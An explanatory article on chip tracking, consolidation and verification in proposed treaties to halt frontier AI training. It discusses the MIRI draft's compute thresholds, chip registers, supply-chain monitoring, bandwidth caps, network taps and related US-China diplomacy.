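# Chip tracking and consolidation in proposed treaties to halt or limit frontier AI

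## Why proposed AI treaties count chips

Since 2023, researchers have drafted several international treaties that would halt or cap the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. To enforce the limit, the treaties would have governments keep track of AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run these systems. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit whose leaders expect that a machine far more capable than humans would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. No government has adopted any of the drafts.

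### Training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs the model on many examples, measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), and call this total "compute". Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the parameters.

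DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that the field uses as a standard of comparison, performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, a single H100 would have needed about 96 years to train DeepSeek-V3. Two thousand H100s running at half speed, which is more realistic, would need about five weeks, and the chips would cost more than $60 million at 2025 prices.

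*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments can verify a limit on training because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier work takes thousands of them. Few firms can make these chips, and most of the world's supply comes from Taiwan. Governments can't control software in the same way, because anyone can copy a training method from a paper, and nobody can recall a model's parameters once a developer has released them openly.

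Scher and colleagues use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training, whereas a planned run's FLOP are easy to estimate. They also see a useful precedent in the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a number that left less room for disputes over wording. AI chips are harder to define than FLOP because no clear line separates them from other advanced chips, so the draft adds up the speed of whatever hardware a site holds and expresses the total in H100-equivalents.

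### From a compute cap to a chip register

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote a treaty whose main provision was a global compute cap. States would ban the development, deployment, possession and use of any system above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and probabilistic risk assessments. The treaty has few provisions on chips. Each state would report the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced hardware, under a procedure that would have to allow for the detection of secret sites. But the treaty does not give a number for "large" or require anyone to move hardware. States would promise to negotiate an inspectorate in good faith, but the treaty itself would not create one.

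MIRI's first version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was far more demanding about hardware. It appeared in September 2025 on the site If Anyone Builds It, alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The ban again starts at 10^24 FLOP, but this version also requires states to gather their chips. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would have to find and register every cluster above a small size (16 H100-equivalents) and move it to a declared facility open to inspection. An International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the body that polices the chemical weapons ban, would check compliance. All member states would sit in the agency's conference, and five of the 15 seats on its council would be reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A simple majority of the council could order a challenge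 inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site.

Scher and colleagues published their full report, here called the MIRI draft, two months later, in November. It keeps the FLOP limits and the 120-day deadline but replaces the broad, UN-style agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. The notes on If Anyone Builds It had already acknowledged that a strong central agency requires a good deal of trust between its members, and had suggested a narrow arrangement between the two leading powers as an alternative. The MIRI draft adopts something close to that, while still aiming for worldwide membership.

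Other proposals count chips to control exports rather than to halt frontier training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 pact against the spread of nuclear weapons. Members would track their most advanced chips and would not export large quantities to states that fail an international agency's safeguards. Frontier training could continue in countries that meet the standard. The MIRI draft also denies chips to non-members, but it restricts members too, so it needs a register of the chips they already own.

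### The limits and the bodies in the MIRI draft

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let anyone carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, without telling the treaty authorities. One H100 at full speed would take nearly four months to reach that threshold, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed it by accident. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, though the authorities could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

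For a run between the two thresholds, a state would have to report it before it starts and submit all the training code and data for review, with an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site would each have to approve the run in writing, wherever in the world it takes place. The code could use only methods on an approved list, and the authorities could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its behaviour worried them. The September version was looser. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, and the agency would keep what it learned confidential unless it found a violation. Under the November text, information about declared runs goes to Washington and Beijing. Inspectors may not take storage devices out of the building, and the authorities must log access to the data, but Scher and colleagues admit that verification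 could leak sensitive information. A company in a third country might reasonably think this is a lot to accept for permission to train a mid-sized model.

The Strict Threshold was already below the state of the art when it was proposed. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The proposal sets the threshold this low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

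A cap on new training does not remove existing models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them with openly released parameters. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using these models. They add a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, and they count any new training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. This limit is meant to prevent anyone from turning a strong old model into a much stronger one.

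Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others. It sets policy, approves challenge inspections and appoints the head of the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff coordinate chip tracking, checks on chip use and research controls. Any Council member can veto the technical staff's decisions. The Council's own decisions need consensus, so on the wording of that article alone, either power could block an inspection of itself. To address such mistrust, the agreement would let each country keep gathering intelligence about the other, and is meant to support that work, so that neither has to rely on the coalition. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body may immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of cluster that states must declare or the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change lapses after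 thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Taiwan is hard to fit into any such agreement because it produces most AI chips, but the two leading members dispute its status. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, yet it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. The authors suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

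### Why chip limits need research limits

A fixed FLOP limit becomes less effective over time because developers learn to do more with the same number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. The Strict Threshold, above which training is banned, is 100 times the Monitored Threshold, above which it must be reported. If that trend continued, developers could match a model trained at the Strict Threshold today without having to report the training in about 4.2 years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). States would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters to keep up, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

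The paper treats sudden jumps as a greater concern than a steady trend, which would at least give warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A method outside deep learning might need few specialised chips or none, which would leave chip accounting with little to detect. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which studies how such agreements should end, also argues that a cap on training compute will not pause AI progress, even if states set it below current practice, because better data and algorithms keep improving AI's abilities.

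The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that would undermine verification or lead toward superintelligence, by which it means an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, and they want these kept narrow, with room for specialised applications. To check compliance they would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, which they think is workable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The chip limits are useful only while the research ban holds, yet the ban looks like the weaker half of the scheme, because inspectors have no register of what a research team has worked out, as they do for chips.

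In November 2025 the authors believed that their agreement would be technically sufficient if states put it in place then, but they warned that delay could make it inadequate. For example, once someone has trained a model that can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require far more intrusive checks on chips.

### What the United States and China have agreed

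The two governments that would have to lead such a treaty reached some agreements on other AI matters in the autumn of 2026. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal did not include export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Within a week, at the end of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides had agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about risks and benefits, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed from the Chinese side. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

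Bessent said in November that the two countries would use the dialogue to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in control. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). President Donald Trump had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

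Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese summary, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

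None of these reported outcomes obliges either country to declare how many AI chips it has or to let anyone inspect them. Around the Shenzhen meeting, chips came up as a subject of rivalry. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence. AsiaOne also reported him saying that China was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own chip industry. If that effort succeeds, inspectors under a treaty will have more factories to monitor.

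The incident channel is the closest match between diplomacy and the draft treaties, since Miotti and Wasil had asked for a hotline between leaders in 2023. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and they outlined a staged route to that agreement, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures. The channel could be a first step of that kind, though neither side would learn anything about the other's chips from it.

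## Finding existing chips and moving them into monitored facilities

The MIRI draft begins with the chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of registering only new chips. They argue that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, so old chips would still matter even as the world's fast-growing stock makes them a smaller share of the total. They also expect a voluntary register to fail, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding something. Article V of the draft therefore makes the search for existing chips compulsory, and Appendix D explains how states might carry it out.

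### What states must declare

Article V applies to every "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s (15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,280 gigabytes). The memory limit makes it harder to spread one training run over many small sites. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job over any network. Internet connections outside data centers are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so ordinary users should not create a covered cluster by accident.

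Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so their owner would not have to declare them. A third server in the same building would bring all 24 chips under the treaty. Fewer chips are needed to exceed the limit if they are newer. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, so seven of them would exceed it. Appendix D repeats the definition without the memory limit, an inconsistency that negotiators would have to fix.

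### What happens to the chips

The register that each state completes in the first 120 days must give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. States update it at least every 90 days. A state might, for example, have to ensure that inspectors can reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If a state keeps its chips in too many places, the Coalition Technical Body can tell it to keep them in fewer.

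Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can normally stay where they are if their operators can secure them and install monitoring equipment. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 have to move. Appendix D has no clear rule for those in between.

After that, a state must give 14 days' notice before it moves any AI chips, at home or abroad. The Technical Body has to approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. There is an exception for emergencies. A broken chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction, so an owner can't write it off and repair it later. Nobody may salvage parts without permission.

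Owners keep their chips, and a company whose cluster moves to a larger site can still use it remotely for permitted work, such as running existing models. Scher and colleagues do not think this is a heavy burden, since cloud customers already work this way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) points out that two of the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also own very little of the hardware they use. The burden might be heavier for a hospital that bought its own machines to keep patient data in the building. If owners refuse, the US government could take the chips by eminent domain and pay compensation.

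States have made registers like this before. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency now monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. A first list of every cluster above 16 H100s would probably be much longer. Consolidation would shorten the list, and chips in a few known places are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues think the only alternative to consolidation for now is destroying the chips, because current chips lack secure features for remote monitoring.

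### Why the line is at 16

The 16-chip limit comes from the treaty's limits on training. At 50% utilisation, an H100 performs about 989 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate. Sixteen of them perform 1.58 × 10^16 per second, so they would reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 operations in 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The Strict Threshold is 100 times higher and would take about two years. The treaty counts every 8-bit operation in full, so developers gain no extra allowance by using less precise numbers.

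The same calculation for larger clusters gives the times below. The last column shows Appendix D's estimate of when states would have found clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
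| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore reach the lower threshold easily, but Scher and colleagues say they would find a banned run "somewhat impractical". The limit gives less protection against post-training, which is banned from 10^23 FLOP. Anyone could download a strong open model and break that rule in 73 days with 16 H100s, which they would not have to declare. Scher and colleagues' reasons for choosing 16 do not cover this case.

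### How a state would search at home

Large sites should be easy to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to know about most of them already, and satellite images or power use can reveal others. They want governments to start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect. The authorities depend on paperwork and people to find smaller clusters.

Owners would have to report every covered cluster from the first day, a duty Scher and colleagues rate as very useful for clusters of all sizes. Officials would then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Scher and colleagues rate these records as very useful for clusters down to about 1,000 H100-equivalents but would not rely on them at 100 or 16. Inspections work well down to 100, as do interviews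 with people such as technicians who install cooling systems.

For the smallest clusters, Scher and colleagues have more confidence in payment and policing. Governments could buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to a monitored site. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. Police could pose as buyers or sellers and watch the black market, including repair shops. Firmware updates that report a chip's location would help less, because owners who want to hide their chips could decline to install them, even if governments bundled them with security patches.

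These ratings are judgements, and no state has tried such a search. Two suspected smuggling cases in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) suggest how well sales records might work. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing the two numbers revealed a possible gap of 50,000 chips, which is the kind of discrepancy a treaty's auditors would hope to find. The comparison did not show where the missing chips were, and Epoch AI says that possibly none went to China. In the other case, US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of chips to China through a front company. The sales records would have listed the front company as the customer, so auditors also need access to the buildings where chips are kept.

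### Two deadlines that conflict

Except for the very largest sites, each date in Appendix D falls at about the time when a cluster of the corresponding size could finish a banned run. However, a cluster just below one of the size thresholds gets far more time. An owner who concealed 900 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 13 days, but the schedule gives the authorities until day 100 to find them.

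The final date also contradicts Article V of the treaty, which gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster. In Appendix D, the search for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100s continues until year 2. Under the appendix, owners should have reported all covered clusters by day 100, so the remaining time may be meant for finding unreported ones. The conflict would remain, because Article V requires states to find unreported clusters within 120 days too.

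A government that followed the appendix could therefore be in breach on day 121. If it found a forgotten cluster of 40 chips in the tenth month, the other side would have trouble telling an honest oversight from a failed attempt at concealment, which would strain a new treaty between rivals. Scher and colleagues mention a slower, staged alternative that allows ten days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000, but they worry that stages would give states more opportunities to hide chips. A final text would need either a later deadline for small clusters or a way for states to correct their registers without penalty.

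### How many chips there are

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because installation takes time, only 12 to 16 million were running. The stock had tripled in a year. Growth has since slowed a little, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the annual increase in computing capacity at 2.6 times. At that rate the total would pass 50 million by the end of 2026. These figures are rough because they cover only the five largest designers of AI chips and ignore chips that owners have retired.

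An incomplete register becomes more dangerous as the stock of chips grows. A search that missed 1% of the stock at the end of 2025 would have left 200,000 H100-equivalents unmonitored, while missing 1% of a stock of 50 million would leave 500,000.

Existing chips are easier to find and move because their ownership is highly concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The United States has received 72% of the computing power added since 2022, and China about 10%. A treaty led by those two governments would therefore cover most chips from the start, and the five companies could account for most of the American ones.

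Less is known about individual buildings. Scher and colleagues assume that relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of chips. At the end of 2025, xAI's two Colossus data centers in Memphis had about 550,000 H100-equivalents and Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana had about 500,000, together 7 to 9% of the chips then running. But the large data centers that researchers have mapped contain only a minority of the world's stock, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. To estimate how quickly states could register the rest, Scher and colleagues fitted a statistical curve to data on known AI clusters. Their assumption that chips are concentrated in few facilities is plausible, and the ownership figures support it, but nobody has confirmed it site by site.

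### Smuggled chips

Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite US export controls. That range still looks right. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, though the true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch's range for the number of physical chips is 211,000 to 1.1 million.

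Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. One calculation added up the known cases and assumed that investigators had caught about a quarter of the total, which gave 530,000. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. Customs data also suggest diversion. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

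Dealers often sell these chips in modest lots. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings on Chinese marketplaces. Among those that gave a quantity, listings for complete servers offered about 1,200 processors on average, and listings for separate cards offered about 400. One dealer told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A cluster of 300 H100s could finish a banned training run in 39 days, but Appendix D leaves clusters of that size until day 100.

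The Chinese government might find many of the chips smuggled into China just by asking their owners, since selling such chips is legal there and the owners have little reason to hide them from Beijing. The United States would find it harder to check the results, because American companies' sales records end with the front companies that first bought the chips.

### Is 16 chips too low?

Critics think the limit is needlessly strict. The largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s do not have enough memory for such a run, and even if they did, it would take them 1,000 years at the speed in the table above, or 2,000 years with 16-bit numbers. Models of that size have not caused a catastrophe, so critics argue that a treaty could safely let people keep enough chips to train one over 50 years. Even after allowing for algorithms ten times as efficient, the limit would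 be about 64 H100s.

The calculation is correct, but Scher and colleagues are trying to prevent training runs 500 times smaller. Sixty-four H100s, which nobody would have to declare, would reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in six months. The threshold is that low to allow for better algorithms. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025 would need only 10^24 FLOP within six years (3^5.7 ≈ 500). The critics' tenfold allowance covers only about two years of such progress, and the treaty might have to last for decades.

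The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered a period when researchers were free to work and publish. Nobody knows what the rate would be under the treaty's research ban. If the ban stopped progress almost completely, 64 chips would be about as safe as the critics say. The case for 16 chips is that some research will continue despite the ban.

### Would the limit have to keep falling?

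If the ban is widely evaded, a limit of 16 chips will soon be too high. If 16 H100s is exactly the right limit on the first day and algorithms keep improving at the pre-ban rate, the limit would have to fall to about five H100s after one year and to one after two and a half. The best gaming cards are probably within a factor of ten of an H100, so the limit would reach them in the fifth year. It would reach a laptop 300 times slower than an H100 in the eighth. A single advance as large as the transformer would immediately lower the right limit from 16 chips to about two.

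This is probably too pessimistic, because the limit may have started lower than it needed to be. If the critics are right that runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP were harmless with 2025 methods, the Strict Threshold started with a safety margin of at least a factor of 500, and the limit would not have to fall to a single H100 for about eight years. To keep it above that level for 20 years, the research ban would have to slow progress from a factor of 3 a year to about 1.6. Without the margin, the ban would have to slow progress to a factor of 1.15 a year, which is close to a standstill.

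Cheaper hardware would make it easier for ordinary buyers to afford enough chips to reach the limit, even if algorithms did not improve. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year. If that continued, the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost around $36,000 in 2035. Far more people would then own covered clusters, and the authorities would have to register them all or raise the limit.

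Lowering the limit would help little. Scher and colleagues suggest that the Technical Body might reduce it to eight H100-equivalents, but that would offset less than eight months of progress at the old rate. They already expect clusters of 16 to be hard to find. For single H100s, they list no search methods and give "Never" as the date for registering them.

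## Tracking new chips and checking what declared chips do

A register of existing chips would soon be out of date. The total computing power of the world's AI chips tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it at the end of that year came from chips less than a year old. Article VI of the MIRI draft therefore has inspectors follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared facility, and Article VII has them check what the chips do there.

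### From the factory to the data center

One plant makes a chip's processor, and another makes its high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies the processor with data. Other plants package the two together, test the result and build it into servers. The Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring of all these stages, and then of sale, transport and installation. If inspectors couldn't track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

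Scher and colleagues leave the inspection methods to an annex. Inspectors might compare counts between production stages. For example, if a packaging plant receives memory for 10,000 chips and ships 9,000, its managers would have to account for the difference. The closest precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh or x-ray large vehicles as they left. Gate checks would be much less useful for chips, which fit in a pocket and are hard to identify from the outside, so inspectors would probably have to work inside the plants.

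The treaty has different trade rules for chips and for the equipment that makes them:

| Item | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs consensus of the Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and equipment | No restriction | Needs the Technical Body's authorisation |

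The rule for equipment is stricter because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for much longer. Without the stricter rule, a state could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member states, although the coalition could stop that too. "Other advanced chips" means anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes smartphone processors. Non-members would therefore need the coalition's permission to import many ordinary electronics parts.

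Article VI also allows the Executive Council to cap the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no state can build up a large reserve before it withdraws. The same article requires the authorities to track all new AI chips until they reach a declared cluster. This wording needs to be fixed because, read literally, it would stop anyone from buying even one new chip for an office, while Article V lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites.

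### Is the supply chain narrow enough to watch?

Scher and colleagues think chip production would be relatively easy to monitor because so few companies are involved. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

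This argument is good for the chips that most of the world uses but weaker for China, whose domestic supply chain Scher and colleagues mention only as a caveat. Even a small Chinese chip industry would matter. On Epoch AI's growth figures, the world's stock will increase by about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Chinese factories made just 1% of that, they would produce 300,000. A government that diverted 1% of those would have 3,000, enough to finish a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in four days.

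Diversion would also be harder to notice. When a Taiwanese factory makes an American design with Korean memory, companies in several countries keep records that auditors can compare. If one country's companies did all the work, a single government could have every record falsified. The United States would then depend on its inspectors inside Chinese plants, and China would depend on its inspectors in the same way if the supply chain were all-American. The treaty's ban on research into better chips and fabrication might slow China's progress, but it would not close existing factories.

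### Inspectors, cameras and the off switch

Once a chip is in a declared facility, its operator must accept continuous checks on how it is used. Article VII lists the methods the Technical Body may choose from: resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, security features on the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators may also have to declare each job, and inspectors can have some jobs rerun to check the declarations. If these methods do not give enough assurance, the operator must power off the chips, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

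Other industries already operate under this kind of supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

Military and intelligence data centers could have fewer foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring. Governments would probably refuse to sign otherwise, but these are also the sites where a government could most easily run a secret project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal rules could hurt the agreement if members see them as unfair.

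### Why slow connections allow inference but hinder training

To train a large model, developers run many copies of it on different data. After each step, the copies have to exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters, so that they stay identical. Copies that only serve users don't need to communicate, because each answers prompts on its own. If inspectors limit the bandwidth between groups of chips, the groups can still serve users but can't efficiently train a model together.

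Training a model requires far more bandwidth than serving it to users. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. One set of its gradients takes up 1.34 terabytes. If each copy of the model sends and receives a set every ten seconds during training, it needs about 260 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving the same model to users needs about 1.4 megabytes per second.

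Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured traffic between two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. In one comparison, training averaged about one gigabyte per second, roughly 100,000 times the ten kilobytes per second for text generation. Image generation reached 700 kilobytes per second, still below the cap of one megabyte per second that they propose for this setup. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the cap, so operators would need an exception for that.

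The obvious way to cheat is to communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each machine trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it with an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Sending 100 gigabytes at one megabyte per second would still take 28 hours, so they conclude that the cap withstands this attack.

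The cap would slow training even more for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. Five hundred ten-second training steps take 83 minutes, but sending one full set of updates under the cap would take more than 15 days. Developers could learn to compress the updates, however. If they compressed them a hundredfold, each exchange would take less than four hours, and the cap would slow training by a factor of only about three or four. Article VIII bans research on distributed training that would help developers evade monitoring, and a bandwidth cap will not work for long without that ban.

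The experiment was small. Its monitoring software ran on the machines under inspection and took a reading every 15 seconds. Such monitoring might be enough between parties that have some trust in each other. Rival governments would probably prefer to replace the fast network cables with slow ones, an option Scher and colleagues suggest.

### Recording the traffic and rerunning a sample

A bandwidth cap limits how much data the chips exchange, but inspectors learn nothing about the content. MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that a treaty between rivals needs evidence about individual jobs. The proposed system would work as follows:

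1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic on the data center's cables.
2. The taps compute a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspecting country receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the records.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The owner has to feed the matching records into a sealed set of computers with no outside connection.
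4. Those computers run the declared model again on the same inputs. If the outputs don't match the records, the chips may have been doing something else. Only a result in an agreed format leaves the room.

The sample can be small because a cheater has to avoid detection on every false record. If inspectors rerun one job in a thousand, someone who falsifies 3,000 jobs has about a 5% chance of not being caught (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05).

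*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates their upfront cost at less than 0.01% of the data center's, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Tapping the much faster connections inside the building is harder, and operators would probably have to phase those taps in.

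A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a software bug or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every error as a violation, but they can't excuse every error either, because a cheat could then pass off violations as errors. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for false alarms in advance and agree on a procedure for investigating any mismatches that remain. Nobody has written that procedure yet, and negotiating it may be as hard as building the hardware.

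*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that governments could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special-purpose hardware and build a data center that both sides trust for sensitive checks. The MIRI draft has no waiting period for this work. If it came into force before the equipment was ready, inspectors would have to watch the chips in person, and operators would have to switch off any that inspectors couldn't check.

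### Security features on the chips

Chips that could report or limit their own use would need fewer inspectors. In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that engineers would need two to five years to make such mechanisms secure against a capable state trying to cheat undetected. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by November 2025, so they counted the two to five years from then. They added one to two years for fitting the mechanisms to existing chips, which puts the finished system between late 2028 and late 2032.

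Location verification was also at an early stage. A chip that reports its position could help inspectors follow a shipment, but Scher and colleagues believed that owners could probably bypass the security of current chips. They recommended that the US government set up a group to develop location verification and other technologies.

Cankaya's 2026 design avoids depending on these features, which suggests that the problem is still unsolved. It relies on guards, cameras and inspections, and uses tamper-evident seals and secret keys inside chips as extra protection. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, "if ever", be able to guarantee that a highly capable adversary has not tampered with a device. Nobody can reliably prove that a manufacturer did not hide a back door in an advanced chip, so neither government could fully trust a processor made by the other.

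### When running a model is the danger

Most of these checks are meant to catch training. Scher and colleagues thought that was enough because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to the creation of superintelligence just by running. That judgement is out of date, because AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. A government could stop every large training run and still have thousands of copies of an approved model work on better algorithms inside a declared data center. A bandwidth cap would not reveal this, because the traffic would look like any other inference.

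Cankaya treats the use of an approved model for a banned purpose as the hardest violation to detect. Records of each model's inputs and outputs could expose it, and a research project big enough to matter would probably leave so many records that a random sample would include some. But a computer program would have to examine private material from companies and their customers and distinguish forbidden AI research from ordinary programming. AI companies already monitor for users who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive that monitoring is.

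In 2025, the rule requiring operators to power off chips that inspectors can't verify looked like a fallback for a few difficult sites. If it now applies to any data center that can run a strong model, the treaty could shut down many of the AI services it was supposed to preserve.

### Keeping the chips or destroying them

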